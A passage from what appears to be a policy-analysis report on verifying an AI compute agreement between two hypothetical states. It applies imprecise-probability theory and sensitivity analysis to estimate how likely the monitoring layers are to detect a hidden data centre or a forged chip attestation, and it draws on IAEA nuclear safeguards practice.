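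Averaging the opinions of different analysts raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people who both regard a pair of events as independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Suppose the events are misses by two verification layers. Averaging the analysts' probabilities for each layer and then multiplying gives a 1/4 chance that both layers miss. Averaging their final answers, 1/9 and 4/9, gives 5/18. The second result is higher because each analyst is either optimistic about both layers or pessimistic about both. Averaging their final answers therefore treats the misses as correlated, although both analysts consider them independent.

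### Choosing the distribution

The results an analyst gets from a uniform distribution depend on how they describe the unknown quantity, so it is not a neutral choice. The encyclopedia attributes a general version of this argument to Chandler. For the smaller violation in the previous section, 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents, Boral's analysts could narrow the detection rate only to between 0.1 and 1 per year. This means an average wait of between one and ten years, because the wait is 1 divided by the rate. The average chance of detection within a year is 0.40 if every rate is equally likely but 0.21 if every wait is equally likely, and the evidence does not favor either assumption.

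In 2010, the philosopher James M. Joyce used cases like this to defend imprecise probabilities. Vallinder illustrates the argument in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* with an urn of marbles of unknown colors. Dividing the possibilities into "black" and "not black" suggests a probability of 1/2 for black, while dividing them among the eleven basic color words of English suggests 1/11. Joyce argues that using any exact figure, however the possibilities are divided, amounts to acting on evidence that the person does not have.

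Verification is also harder than the marble case because Arden may know more than Boral and cheat only when detection is unlikely. Suppose attestation detects a violation with probability 0.1 if Arden can forge reports and 0.95 if it can't, and Boral considers the two cases equally likely. The average detection probability is about 0.53. Now suppose Arden would attempt the violation half the time if it could forge reports and only 5 percent of the time if it couldn't. If Arden attempts the violation, there is then a 91 percent chance that it can forge reports, and the average detection probability falls to 0.18. The relevant figure is 0.18 because a detection probability assumes that the party attempts the violation. A Bayesian can make this correction, but only by estimating how Arden's private knowledge affects its choices.

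### Elga's sequence of bets

Ranges have problems too. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never hold a range of probabilities for a claim. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same claim, one right after the other, and you know in advance that you will be offered both. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, so refusing both makes no sense.

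Suppose your probability for the claim is the range from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of Bet A is between −$5 and $12.50, and the expected value of Bet B is between −$7.50 and $10. Many rules for acting on ranges allow you to refuse any bet whose expected value could be negative. You could therefore refuse A, then refuse B, and give up the $5 you were certain to gain by taking both.

Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all.

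- **Use the midpoint.** You would treat the range as 0.45 and value a $100 ticket on the claim at exactly $45. If the evidence cannot justify an exact probability, it is odd that it should justify an exact price.
- **Narrow the range after each choice.** Refusing A would shrink your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so you would then accept B. But refusing a bet is not evidence about the claim.
- **Follow a plan.** Having refused A, you would be committed to accepting B. Yet someone offered only B could refuse it, even though the money at stake in B is the same.

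The midpoint rule is also flawed because its answer depends on the stage at which the analyst takes the midpoint. Boral's analysts would get 0.67 by taking the midpoint of the regime's range, but 0.74 by setting every input on the hidden route to its midpoint.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga acknowledges an error and accepts that his argument does not apply to one rule, which is to choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. Suppose someone with a range of 0 to 1 follows this rule and thinks ahead. If they accepted A, they would also accept B, because the pair guarantees $5. If they refused A, they would also refuse B, because B alone could lose $10. Accepting A is therefore better. Chandler also replies to Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014). Isaac Levi had already accepted the consequence that Elga finds absurd,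 holding that a rational person may evaluate the two bets by different probabilities from the same set.

Suppose the claim is that Arden can forge attestation reports, and the bets are two contracts that Boral's verification agency considers a day apart. The first, for equipment to read the reports, gains $15 million if forgery is impossible and loses $10 million if it is possible. The second, for manual inspections, has the opposite payoffs. An agency that judges each contract separately could refuse both and forgo a certain $5 million. It can avoid this by considering them together, since the pair is worth $5 million at every probability in the range. If nobody could have foreseen the second contract, Elga's argument would not apply, because it assumes that you know about both bets from the start.

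### Dilation

New evidence sometimes widens a probability range, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman analyzed its mathematics in 1993, and a 2010 puzzle by Roger White drew philosophers' attention to it.

In White's puzzle, a friend picks a claim about which you know nothing. The friend writes whichever is true, the claim or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. Paint hides which side is which. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. Before you looked, your probability for heads was exactly 0.5. Now you know the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability for heads becomes the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed facing up.

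An informant's report could do this to Boral's estimate. In the earlier example of 100 racks, a random sample of 50 has a 0.5 chance of including the bad one. Suppose that before the inspectors open any racks, an informant reports that the sample includes the bad rack. If Boral knows nothing about the informant's honesty, the probability widens from 0.5 to a range of 0 to 1, because the bad rack is in the sample only if the informant is telling the truth. A report that the sample missed the bad rack would have the same effect.

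White objects that Boral can foresee that its range will be 0 to 1 whatever the informant reports, so its range should be 0 to 1 already. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires a person's current beliefs to match the beliefs they expect to hold later. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with this principle, so defenders of the account must reject the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

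Dilation also undermines a familiar Bayesian result. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that a Bayesian should always find free information worth having before a final decision. Suppose Boral judges each option by its worst expected value and can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the bad rack is in the sample. Before the informant speaks, the ticket has an expected profit of 10 cents. Afterward, its worst expected value is a loss of 40 cents, so Boral would decline. If Boral had to hear the report before buying, it would pay up to 10 cents to avoid hearing it. Elga mentions this willingness to pay to avoid relevant information as a drawback of the worst-case rule.

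Defenders of ranges answer that the report was relevant all along. Analysts with different opinions of the informant would all start at 0.5 for the rack and reach very different probabilities after the report, without any of them making a mistake. The two possible reports also leave Boral in different positions, even though both produce a range of 0 to 1. If Boral later learns that the informant is right 90 percent of the time, the first report implies a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.1. The credal set preserves this difference because it links the rack to the informant's honesty, while the range alone does not.

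Boral should record each informant's past reports and estimate the informant's reliability before using a new report. If that reliability is 0.6 to 0.95, the first report would give a probability of 0.6 to 0.95 for the rack. If Boral knows nothing about an informant, it can keep the figure from the random sample and note the report separately, because otherwise Arden could widen Boral's ranges by sending it anonymous messages.

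The width of a range does not measure the amount of evidence behind it, because new evidence can widen the range, an effect called dilation. Disagreement can also widen it, so two equally good test teams with opposite findings may justify a wider range than one team would.

### Belief inertia

A range of 0 to 1 can stay at 0 to 1 forever. Suppose experts spend two years trying to forge attestation reports and fail. They would certainly fail if forgery were impossible, and would fail with probability 0.2 if it were possible. Let p be the initial probability that forgery is impossible. After the failed attempt, Bayes' rule gives

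p / [p + 0.2(1 − p)].

| Initial probability that forgery is impossible | After the failed attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.36 to 0.98 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

If p starts at 0 or 1, it stays there. Every value in between can still be reached from some starting p, so an analyst who began with the full range has learned nothing from two years of expert work.

Joyce was willing to accept this in cases of extreme ignorance. Vallinder quotes him as writing, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". To learn from data, a person needs some prior opinion about what the data would show, and someone who is completely ignorant has none.

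Joyce also described, but did not endorse, a possible remedy, which is to exclude starting opinions that are nearly certain of one outcome or that rule out whole intervals of possible rates. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. Suppose the initial range for a layer is 0.1 to 0.95 and the layer then detects 500 of 1,000 trial violations. A starting opinion with an average of 0.92, held as firmly as if it came from 20,000 earlier trials, would still average 0.90 afterwards. Similar opinions preserve every other value in the initial range, so the range cannot shrink.

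According to Vallinder, this problem is widespread. If a credal set had to include every opinion compatible with the evidence, almost any claim that the evidence neither proved nor disproved would keep a range of 0 to 1. He suggests accepting that the initial set is partly a matter of choice, or giving each opinion in the set a weight that changes with the evidence. Another option is to discard opinions that assigned a very low probability to what happened. This would remove the stubborn opinion in the example, but the final range could depend on the order the evidence arrived in.

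Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise probabilities. The imprecise beta model also avoids it, because the analyst fixes s, the number of imaginary trials, in advance. But the evidence does not determine the value of s, so Vallinder's point is partly right.

An analyst who starts with a range of 0 to 1 should therefore decide before testing how each possible result would change the range. Without a rule such as a fixed s, even a perfect test record would leave the layer unproven.

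### Which to report

A single distribution is defensible when a known procedure or a long, relevant test record supports it. When auditors choose 150 of Arden's records at random, the sampling procedure determines the distribution for how many false records they pick. A distribution for a layer that has faced hundreds of realistic trials is almost as well supported, provided that Arden has no better method than the test team. The analyst can check whether one distribution is enough by repeating the calculation with others that colleagues would defend. It is enough if the answer barely changes.

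The result of this check depends on the question. For the hidden data center, linking the three doubts lowered the mean probability of detection only from 0.87 to 0.83, so either figure might do if Boral wanted a rough average. But linking them also raised the chance that this probability is below 0.6 from 0.5 percent to 10 percent, and those answers are too far apart for Boral to use either one alone.

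A range is better when analysts can justify its bounds but have no basis for weighting the values between them, as with most untested layers. It is also better when Arden can learn the true detection probability before deciding whether to cheat. For attestation, the analysts should describe the two possible cases along with the range.

It often makes sense to report both a range and a single distribution. Lyon (2017), in *Vague Credence*, treats a precise probability and a range as two aspects of the same uncertain opinion, and presents evidence that using both can make a group's combined estimates more accurate. Boral's analysts could report a range of 0.35 to 0.99 for the regime. They could add that uniform distributions on the hidden route give an average of 0.74 if the doubts are unrelated and 0.70 if the three layers share them. Both averages assume that Arden's decision to cheat is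 unrelated to how well the layers work. If Arden has tested the layers privately, the true average is probably lower.

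## Finding the layer whose uncertainty decides the conclusion

Boral's analysts would like more certainty than either a range of 0.35 to 0.99 or an average of about 0.7 gives them, but they don't have the resources to test every layer. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a result depends on its inputs, can help them find the layer whose uncertainty adds most to the width of the regime's range. In this example, it is not the layer with the widest range of its own, although that layer seems the obvious choice.

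### Pinching

Pinching means replacing one input's range with a single value and repeating the calculation to see how much the range of the result shrinks. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, measure the effect as a percentage:

100 × (1 − width after pinching / width before pinching).

Nobody knows the true value of the pinched input, so this is a thought experiment about what better evidence might achieve.

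Human sources, for example, have a detection probability between 0.1 and 0.6, with a midpoint of 0.35. If the layers are independent, fixing human sources at 0.35 and every other layer at its lower bound gives a detection probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.64 for a hidden data center and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.71 for a declared one. The regime's lower bound is the smaller of these two probabilities, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

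The table repeats this for each layer. Without pinching, the regime's range is 0.50 to 0.99.

| Pinched layer | Its own range | Regime's range with the layer at its midpoint | Reduction in width | Reduction for other values in the layer's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.64 to 0.99 | 29% | 2% to 56% |
| Remote sensing | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 26% | 11% to 29% |
| Chip accounting | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 22% | 4% to 23% |
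| On-chip attestation | 0.1 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.99 | Under 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Network taps | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0% | Under 1% |

Attestation has the widest range of any layer but almost no effect on the result. It helps detect violations at declared sites, where the detection probability is at least 0.60 even if attestation works badly. If Arden built a hidden data center instead, the detection probability could be as low as 0.50, and narrowing the range for attestation would not change that.

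Human sources have the largest effect because they cover both routes. Pinching remote sensing raises the hidden route's lower bound more, to 0.72, but the regime's lower bound reaches only 0.60 because Arden could misuse a declared site instead.

Human sources rank first because of a simplification. Boral's analysts gave this layer the same range on both routes, and the calculation treats its two values as one unknown. If they were separate unknowns, learning the value for hidden sites would raise the regime's lower bound only to 0.60, and human sources would rank slightly below chip accounting.

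The choice of the midpoint is also arbitrary, so the table's last column shows how the reduction varies with the value chosen. The ranges for human sources, remote sensing and chip accounting overlap, so their order is uncertain. But no value of attestation or the taps reduces the width by more than 2 percent, so the analysts can be fairly confident that they shouldn't start with either.

Ferson and Tucker make the same check in a case study of a sea dike whose reliability depends on six uncertain inputs. Pinching one of them, a factor for uncertainty about the model, narrowed the result by 41 to 60 percent, depending on the value chosen. Pinching wave height narrowed it by 15 to 30 percent, and pinching the thickness of the dike's facing blocks by 9 to 11 percent. These ranges do not overlap, so the three inputs rank in the same order whatever values the analyst picks.

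Pinching one layer at a time can miss the combined effect of learning about two. If Boral fixes remote sensing at its midpoint, the regime's lower bound is 0.60. If it also fixes the network taps at their midpoint, the lower bound rises to 0.72, even though pinching the taps alone had no effect.

Dropping an input from the analysis because it looks unimportant is risky for the same reason. Iskandar suggests fixing some low-influence inputs at representative values to save computing time, where the analyst can justify it. Ferson and Tucker object that several inputs may matter together even if none matters alone. If Boral's analysts had set attestation and the taps to their midpoints at the start, they would have expected better knowledge of remote sensing to raise the regime's lower bound to 0.72 instead of 0.60.

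### How dependence changes the ranking

When dependence is unknown, the regime's range is 0.30 to 1. Each route's lower bound is set by its best layer, so a layer matters only if it could become the best one. Pinching remote sensing or chip accounting to 0.55 raises the regime's lower bound to 0.50. It can't rise further because the network taps' lower bound on the declared route is 0.50. Pinching human sources to 0.35 raises the regime's lower bound only to 0.35. Human sources therefore fall from first place to third, although no layer's range has changed.

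An analyst can also pinch the dependence. One of Ferson and Tucker's examples adds two uncertain numbers without assuming anything about how they are related. Assuming independence narrows the sum by about 30 percent, nearly as much as choosing one exact probability distribution for either number. Fixing either number at a single value narrows it by about 66 percent. For Boral, replacing unknown dependence with independence narrows the range by 29 percent, from 0.30–1 to 0.50–0.99. Pinching remote sensing gives the same reduction.

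The range that Boral's analysts adopted, 0.35 to 0.99, allows for a probability c, between 0 and 0.3, that a common cause disables every layer. Fixing c at 0.15 gives a range of 0.42 to 0.84, which is 35 percent narrower. Fixing human sources at 0.35 instead gives 0.45 to 0.99, which is only 16 percent narrower. By this measure, the uncertainty about c matters more than the uncertainty about any single layer.

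However, much of the narrowing from fixing c comes from a fall in the upper bound, so Boral would also learn that its best-case chance of detection is lower than it had thought. If Boral mainly wants assurance that detection is likely, it should look at the lower bound, which rises slightly more when the analysts fix human sources.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis starts from the result a party needs and works backward to the input that would produce it. Suppose Boral's government requires a detection probability of at least 0.8. The table shows how high one layer's lower bound would have to be for its route to reach 0.8, with the other layers independent and at their lower bounds.

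| Evasion route | Layer to improve | Lower bound now | Lower bound needed | Upper bound now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data center | Remote sensing | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Hidden data center | Chip accounting | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Hidden data center | Human sources | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Misuse of a declared site | On-chip attestation | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Misuse of a declared site | Network taps | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
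| Misuse of a declared site | Human sources | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.6 |

Boral has to raise the values for both routes to bring the whole regime to 0.8. Human sources are the only layer that could achieve this if improved alone, and their lower bound would have to reach 0.64.

But 0.64 is above the layer's current upper bound of 0.6. Even if research showed that human sources were as good as the analysts think possible, the regime's lower bound would be 0.78. Boral would have to improve the layer itself, for example by negotiating better protection for whistleblowers.

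Both routes could reach the required level of 0.8 without any improvement to the layers, if the detection probability turned out to be at least 0.68 for remote sensing and at least 0.56 for attestation. Both values are well inside the current ranges. Attestation looked unimportant when pinched alone, but it becomes important if detection on the hidden route turns out to be strong.

Common causes change this calculation. If c could be as high as 0.3, the regime's lower bound cannot exceed 0.7 even if every layer works perfectly. Boral would have to reduce the upper bound on c to below 0.2 before better layers could raise the regime's lower bound to 0.8. With an upper bound of 0.1 on c, remote sensing would need a lower bound of 0.82 and attestation one of 0.75.

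### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers often rank the parts of a system by Birnbaum importance, a measure that the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced in the late 1960s. It is the rate at which the system's reliability rises as one part becomes more reliable. For independent layers on one route, the importance of layer i is

∂P/∂pᵢ = the product of (1 − pⱼ) over every other layer j.

This is the chance that all the other layers miss the violation, which is when layer i makes the difference.

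With every layer at its lower bound, the importance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for chip accounting, 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for remote sensing and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for human sources. Raising chip accounting's detection probability by 0.01 would therefore raise the regime's by 0.0072. Attestation and the taps have an importance of zero because they belong to the stronger route, where a small improvement does not raise the regime's detection probability.

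Human sources rank last of the three layers on the hidden route by Birnbaum importance, but they came first when pinched. The rankings differ because Birnbaum importance measures the effect of small changes, while pinching can remove a large uncertainty. Chip accounting keeps its importance of 0.72 only until its detection probability reaches about 0.44. At that point the hidden route is as strong as the declared one, and improving chip accounting further does not strengthen the regime. Improvements to human sources have no such limit because they help on both routes.

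Birnbaum importance also doesn't account for how uncertain the layer is. In the dike study, the result changed fastest with the steepness of the waves, but Ferson and Tucker could narrow the result by only about 4 percent by pinching this input because they already knew it fairly precisely. The result changed much more slowly with the factor for doubts about the model, yet that factor contributed most to the uncertainty. Birnbaum importance is therefore better for deciding which layer to improve a little, and pinching is better for deciding which to study.

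### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of a result among its inputs. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic index as the share of the variance an analyst could expect to remove by fixing one input. An index of 1 means this input determines the result. If the indices add up to less than 1, the rest of the variance comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

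Unlike pinching, the method needs a probability distribution for every input. If each layer on the hidden route has a uniform distribution over its range and the uncertainties are independent, remote sensing contributes 52 percent of the variance, chip accounting contributes 26 percent, and human sources contribute 13 percent. Interactions between layers contribute the other 9 percent.

Pinching gives the same order for the hidden route alone, with reductions of 50, 38 and 29 percent. These add up to 117 percent because the width of a range does not divide among its causes as variance does. Ferson and Tucker use the term "anova myth" for the belief that every measure of uncertainty must divide in this way. The idea comes from a statistical method called analysis of variance, or ANOVA. They give the example of three numbers that each lie between 0 and 2, so their product lies between 0 and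 8. Fixing any one of the numbers at 1 halves that range, so each is responsible for 50 percent of the width, and this would still be true if there were a hundred of them.

The indices also depend on which distribution the analysts choose within the same range. If they thought remote sensing worked either badly or well, and gave its detection probability equal chances of being 0.2 or 0.9, its share of the variance would rise from 52 to 71 percent. If they were almost sure the true value was near 0.55, its share would be close to zero. *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities* (2017) deals with this by calculating a range for each Sobol index when the inputs are p-boxes. If the ranges for two layers overlap, the evidence does not determine which matters more.

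### Varying one input at a time

The most common kind of sensitivity analysis is simpler than any of these. The analyst sets every input to a central value, then moves one at a time up and down while keeping the others at their central values. The results below are for Boral's regime and assume independent layers.

| Layer varied | Regime's detection probability with the other layers at their midpoints |
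|---|---|
| Remote sensing | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Chip accounting | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| Human sources | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| On-chip attestation | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Network taps | 0.85 to 0.87 |

When several layers are poor at once, the same inputs allow a detection probability of 0.50, but the lowest figure in the table is 0.77. A reader relying on the table could therefore underestimate how far the regime can fall below the required level. The method never includes such combinations, whereas pinching does because it fixes one layer and lets the others take any value in their ranges.

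*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), by Saltelli and Annoni, uses geometry to show how much this method leaves out. With three inputs, every possible combination is a point in a cube. Moving one input at a time from the center stays within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half the cube. With five inputs, as in Boral's case, the equivalent sphere fills 16 percent of the space, and with ten it fills 0.25 percent. The worst combinations are in the corners, outside the sphere.

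Changing one input at a time works if the inputs have purely additive effects. Otherwise it can miss most of what matters, yet it remains popular. In a 2019 systematic review, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42 percent of the highly cited papers they examined did not explore the possible inputs properly. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons. When only one input changes, it is easy to explain why the result changed, and modelers are often reluctant to move far from a baseline they trust. A full analysis may also produce a range so wide that the client does not want to see it.

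### A model of AI and nuclear proliferation

A recent model of nuclear proliferation shows how much these choices matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies for hiding a nuclear weapons program and technologies for detecting one. Each side has a capability index, which starts at 20 for hiding and 50 for detection. The gap between the two indices determines the probability that others detect a secret program, which never falls below 0.10. States attempt such programs at a rate of 0.05 per year, which can rise to as much as 0.20 if hiding gets far enough ahead.

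The main result is the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. If the rate of attempts stays constant, the expected number is 0.17 when AI progress levels off, 0.26 when progress is steady and 0.40 when capabilities double every seven months. In the fastest case, it rises to 1.44 if states also respond to the better odds by making more attempts.

Allison and Herzog then vary six parameters one at a time.

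| Parameter | Baseline | Values tried | Reported effect on undetected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the boost to attempts | 3 | 1 to 5 | More than doubles them |
| Minimum detection probability | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 | About 25%, for a change from 0.25 to 0.05 |
| Ceiling on hiding technology | 120 | 100 to 140 | About 40% |
| Gap at which the boost takes hold | 40 | 20 to 60 | About 40% |
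| Steepness of the boost | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Negligible |
| Steepness of the detection curve | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.60 | Negligible |

In all these checks, faster AI progress led to more undetected attempts, which supports the article's broad conclusion. The article's ranking of the parameters is less secure. Allison and Herzog call the boost and the minimum detection probability the strongest policy levers, in order of effect size, but two other parameters have larger reported effects than the minimum. Governments may find the minimum easier to raise than the others are to change, but that is a reason other than effect size for ranking it near the top.

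Some of the reported effects also do not fit the model's equations. The number of undetected attempts is proportional to 1 minus the minimum detection probability, so raising the minimum from 0.10 to 0.15 should cut undetected attempts by about 6 percent. Yet Allison and Herzog say in the main text that this halves them in the fastest scenarios. They also say that increasing the boost from 1 to 5 more than doubles undetected attempts for all three rates of AI progress. The published totals imply that this is true only for the fastest rate, where the number would rise from about 0.75 to 2.13. For steady progress it would rise from 0.29 to 0.43, and if progress levels off it would hardly change, because hiding never gets far enough ahead to trigger the boost.

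The six checks leave several other assumptions fixed, including the starting values of the two indices, the basic rate of attempts, and the size and timing of improvements in detection. Allison and Herzog vary some of these elsewhere in the article. They compare ordinary improvements in detection with a much larger program, and they report in a note that the results are stable if the starting gap or the rate of attempts changes by 20 percent. But the number of undetected attempts is proportional to the basic rate, so changing the rate by 20 percent also changes that number by 20 percent. The article's count of past secret programs gives a rate of 0.11 per year if it includes those that began before 1991. Using 0.11 instead of 0.05 would more than double every total.

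The checks also do not change two parameters together. If states responded to a smaller gap, the boost would take effect earlier and its size would matter more. Allison and Herzog provide an online version of the model that readers can use to explore such combinations. Analysts of a verification regime should explore them before publishing a ranking.

### Deciding which tests to pay for

A layer is worth testing when a plausible result would change a decision. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of better decisions from a test its value of information. A test that narrows a range but changes no decision has no value in this sense.

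The inspection program from the previous section costs 5 units and would halve the chance of a miss, which costs 100 units, so it is worth buying if that chance is above 0.10. For the hidden route with independent layers, the chance could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.50. Buying the program would waste 4.5 units if the chance were 0.01, and not buying it would lose 20 units if the chance were 0.50. A test that revealed the true chance would prevent either mistake.

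Let w be the probability that the chance of a miss is 0.50, and suppose it is otherwise 0.01. The perfect test is then worth the smaller of 20w and 4.5(1 − w). Its value peaks at about 3.7 units, when w is about 0.18. Spreading probability over the values in between cannot raise this maximum. Boral can therefore refuse to pay 4 units for any such test without agreeing on a distribution.

The answer is different when the decision is whether to sign the agreement. Suppose Boral will sign only if the regime's lower bound is at least 0.8. As long as c might be 0.3, no test of a layer could lead Boral to sign, so it should spend money on common causes first.

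Suppose Boral has removed the common causes and the layers are independent. No single test could then raise the lower bound to 0.8, but good results for both remote sensing and attestation would. A single bad result would not rule out 0.8, because the regime's upper bound would still be 0.94 even if remote sensing had a detection probability of only 0.2. Boral should therefore plan the two tests together.

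For remote sensing, the lower bound has to reach 0.68. If the analysts would defend only a 0.6 probability that the trials resemble Arden's real attempt, the lower bound cannot exceed 0.6, however many trials they run. If a better test team raised that probability to 0.8, twelve detections in twelve trials would be enough under the imprecise beta model with s = 2. One miss would raise the requirement to 19 trials. Even if satellites could find 90 percent of concealed buildings, the chance of detecting all twelve would be only 28 percent, so Boral should probably plan for more than twelve trials.

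Attestation's probability of detecting a violation needs a lower bound of at least 0.56. In the earlier example, one expert team's failure to forge reports raised the lowest probability that forgery is impossible from 0.1 to 0.36. Attestation detects a violation with probability 0.95 if forgery is impossible and 0.1 if it is possible, so the lower bound on its detection probability would be 0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.1, or about 0.40. A second failure by an independent team would raise this detection bound above 0.7, but repeating the same trial would add little. Both detection bounds are too high if Arden is more likely to cheat after succeeding at forgery in private.

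Boral should usually begin with remote sensing. If that test goes badly and chip accounting cannot reach 0.72 instead, the hidden route will stay below the required level, so there is little point in paying two teams to attack the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and sorted their measures into 15 types for keeping monitored facilities under control and 8 for finding hidden ones. They conclude that hidden sites have received less attention than declared ones, although they expect searches for hidden sites to fail first.

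## Deciding whether a range of assurance is good enough

Boral's government requires a detection probability of at least 0.8, but that threshold needs to be justified, just as an estimate does. One way to justify it is to ask how likely detection must be to deter Arden from cheating.

### The detection probability that deters

Suppose Arden gains G from a violation that stays secret and loses L if Boral catches it, with both measured against honest compliance. If the detection probability is p, Arden's expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating stops paying when

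p ≥ G / (G + L).

*Timely inspection and deterrence* states the same condition in words: inspections deter a violation if the inspected party expects to gain less from illegal behavior than from legal behavior. It also covers agreements with a critical time for detection, like Boral's 12-month limit.

Only the ratio of G to L matters.

| Detection probability | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | A quarter of the loss |
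| 0.5 | Equal to the loss |
| 0.8 | Four times the loss |
| 0.9 | Nine times the loss |

A required level of 0.8 therefore makes sense if Boral thinks Arden could gain up to four times as much from a secret success as it would lose by being caught. If the loss were four times the gain, 0.2 would be enough.

Boral does not know G or L exactly. G depends on what a secret model would be worth and on how many chips Arden could use. L depends on the penalties and on what Arden would lose if the agreement collapsed. If Boral's analysts put G between 2 and 8 units and L between 1 and 4, the required level lies between 2/6 and 8/9, or 0.33 and 0.89. The regime's range of 0.35 to 0.99 covers almost all of that range, so Boral cannot tell from this evidence whether the regime deters Arden.

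Boral can lower the required level by raising the penalty. If the gain G is four times the loss L, doubling L reduces the level from 0.8 to 0.67. To reduce it to 0.35, the regime's lower bound, Boral would have to raise L from a quarter of G to almost twice G.

The formula also assumes that Boral punishes every violation it detects. If Boral might hesitate because the evidence is ambiguous or because responding would harm its own interests, Arden will multiply p by the chance that Boral acts. With a 0.9 chance of action, the required detection probability rises from 0.8 to 0.89. If the chance of action is below 0.8, even certain detection would not deter Arden.

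False alarms also weaken deterrence, because Arden can be penalized even when it is honest. If an honest Arden would face the same loss L with probability α, the required level rises to (G + αL)/(G + L). If G is four times L and the false-alarm probability is 0.05, the required level is 0.81 instead of 0.80.

Deterrence depends on Arden's estimate of p rather than Boral's. If p is 0.9 but Arden believes it is 0.5, the regime does not deter Arden. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) examines inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. Boral could announce the odds of its random inspections while keeping the schedule secret. If deterrence fails, Boral still needs to catch the violation. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants first to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it as surely and as soon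 as possible.

### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with numerical goals for decades. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed goals to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1977 for the amount of material, the time to detection, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The group called its numbers provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

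The safeguards glossary of the IAEA lists three common levels for the detection probability that inspectors aim for when they sample declared material: 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 0.9 (high). To reach a chosen level, inspectors check

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

items, rounded up, where N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the violation, and D is the smallest number of items a violator would have to falsify. Suppose a violation in a declared data center would occupy at least 10 of 100 racks. Inspectors would open 3 racks for the low level, 7 for the medium level and 21 for the high one.

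The level is a target for sampling, and actual detection can fall short of it. If one rack in 100 is false and inspectors open 90, they have a 90 percent chance of opening it. If their instruments detect a false rack 80 percent of the time when it is opened, the overall chance of detection is 72 percent.

The amount and the time are based on what a violator would need. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms, roughly the quantity at which the agency cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. The time depends on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon components. The glossary estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested its conversion facilities. An AI agreement could set its deadlines the same way, by assuming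 that the hidden building and the training software are ready before the chips arrive.

The agency generally keeps the false-alarm probability of its statistical tests to about 1 percent, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm. Even at that rate, false alarms become likely when an agreement covers many sites. If 100 honest data centers each faced one independent test, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63 percent.

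The 0.9 applies to random samples of declared items, where inspectors can calculate the chance of selecting a false one. It does not cover hidden facilities or forged attestation reports, so Boral should not adopt it as a standard for its whole regime.

### What a clean result shows

Once the agreement is running, Boral will want to know how likely it is that Arden is cheating. If π is the probability of a violation before monitoring starts, and the regime never raises false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a period with no alarm as

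π(1 − p) / [π(1 − p) + (1 − π)].

Suppose Boral's analysts put π between 0.05 and 0.30. The table uses the regime's range for independent layers (0.496 to 0.992 before rounding) and the value of 0.868 from setting every layer to its midpoint.

| Initial chance of a violation | p = 0.496 | p = 0.868 | p = 0.992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| 0.175 | 9.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.30 | 18% | 5.3% | 0.3% |

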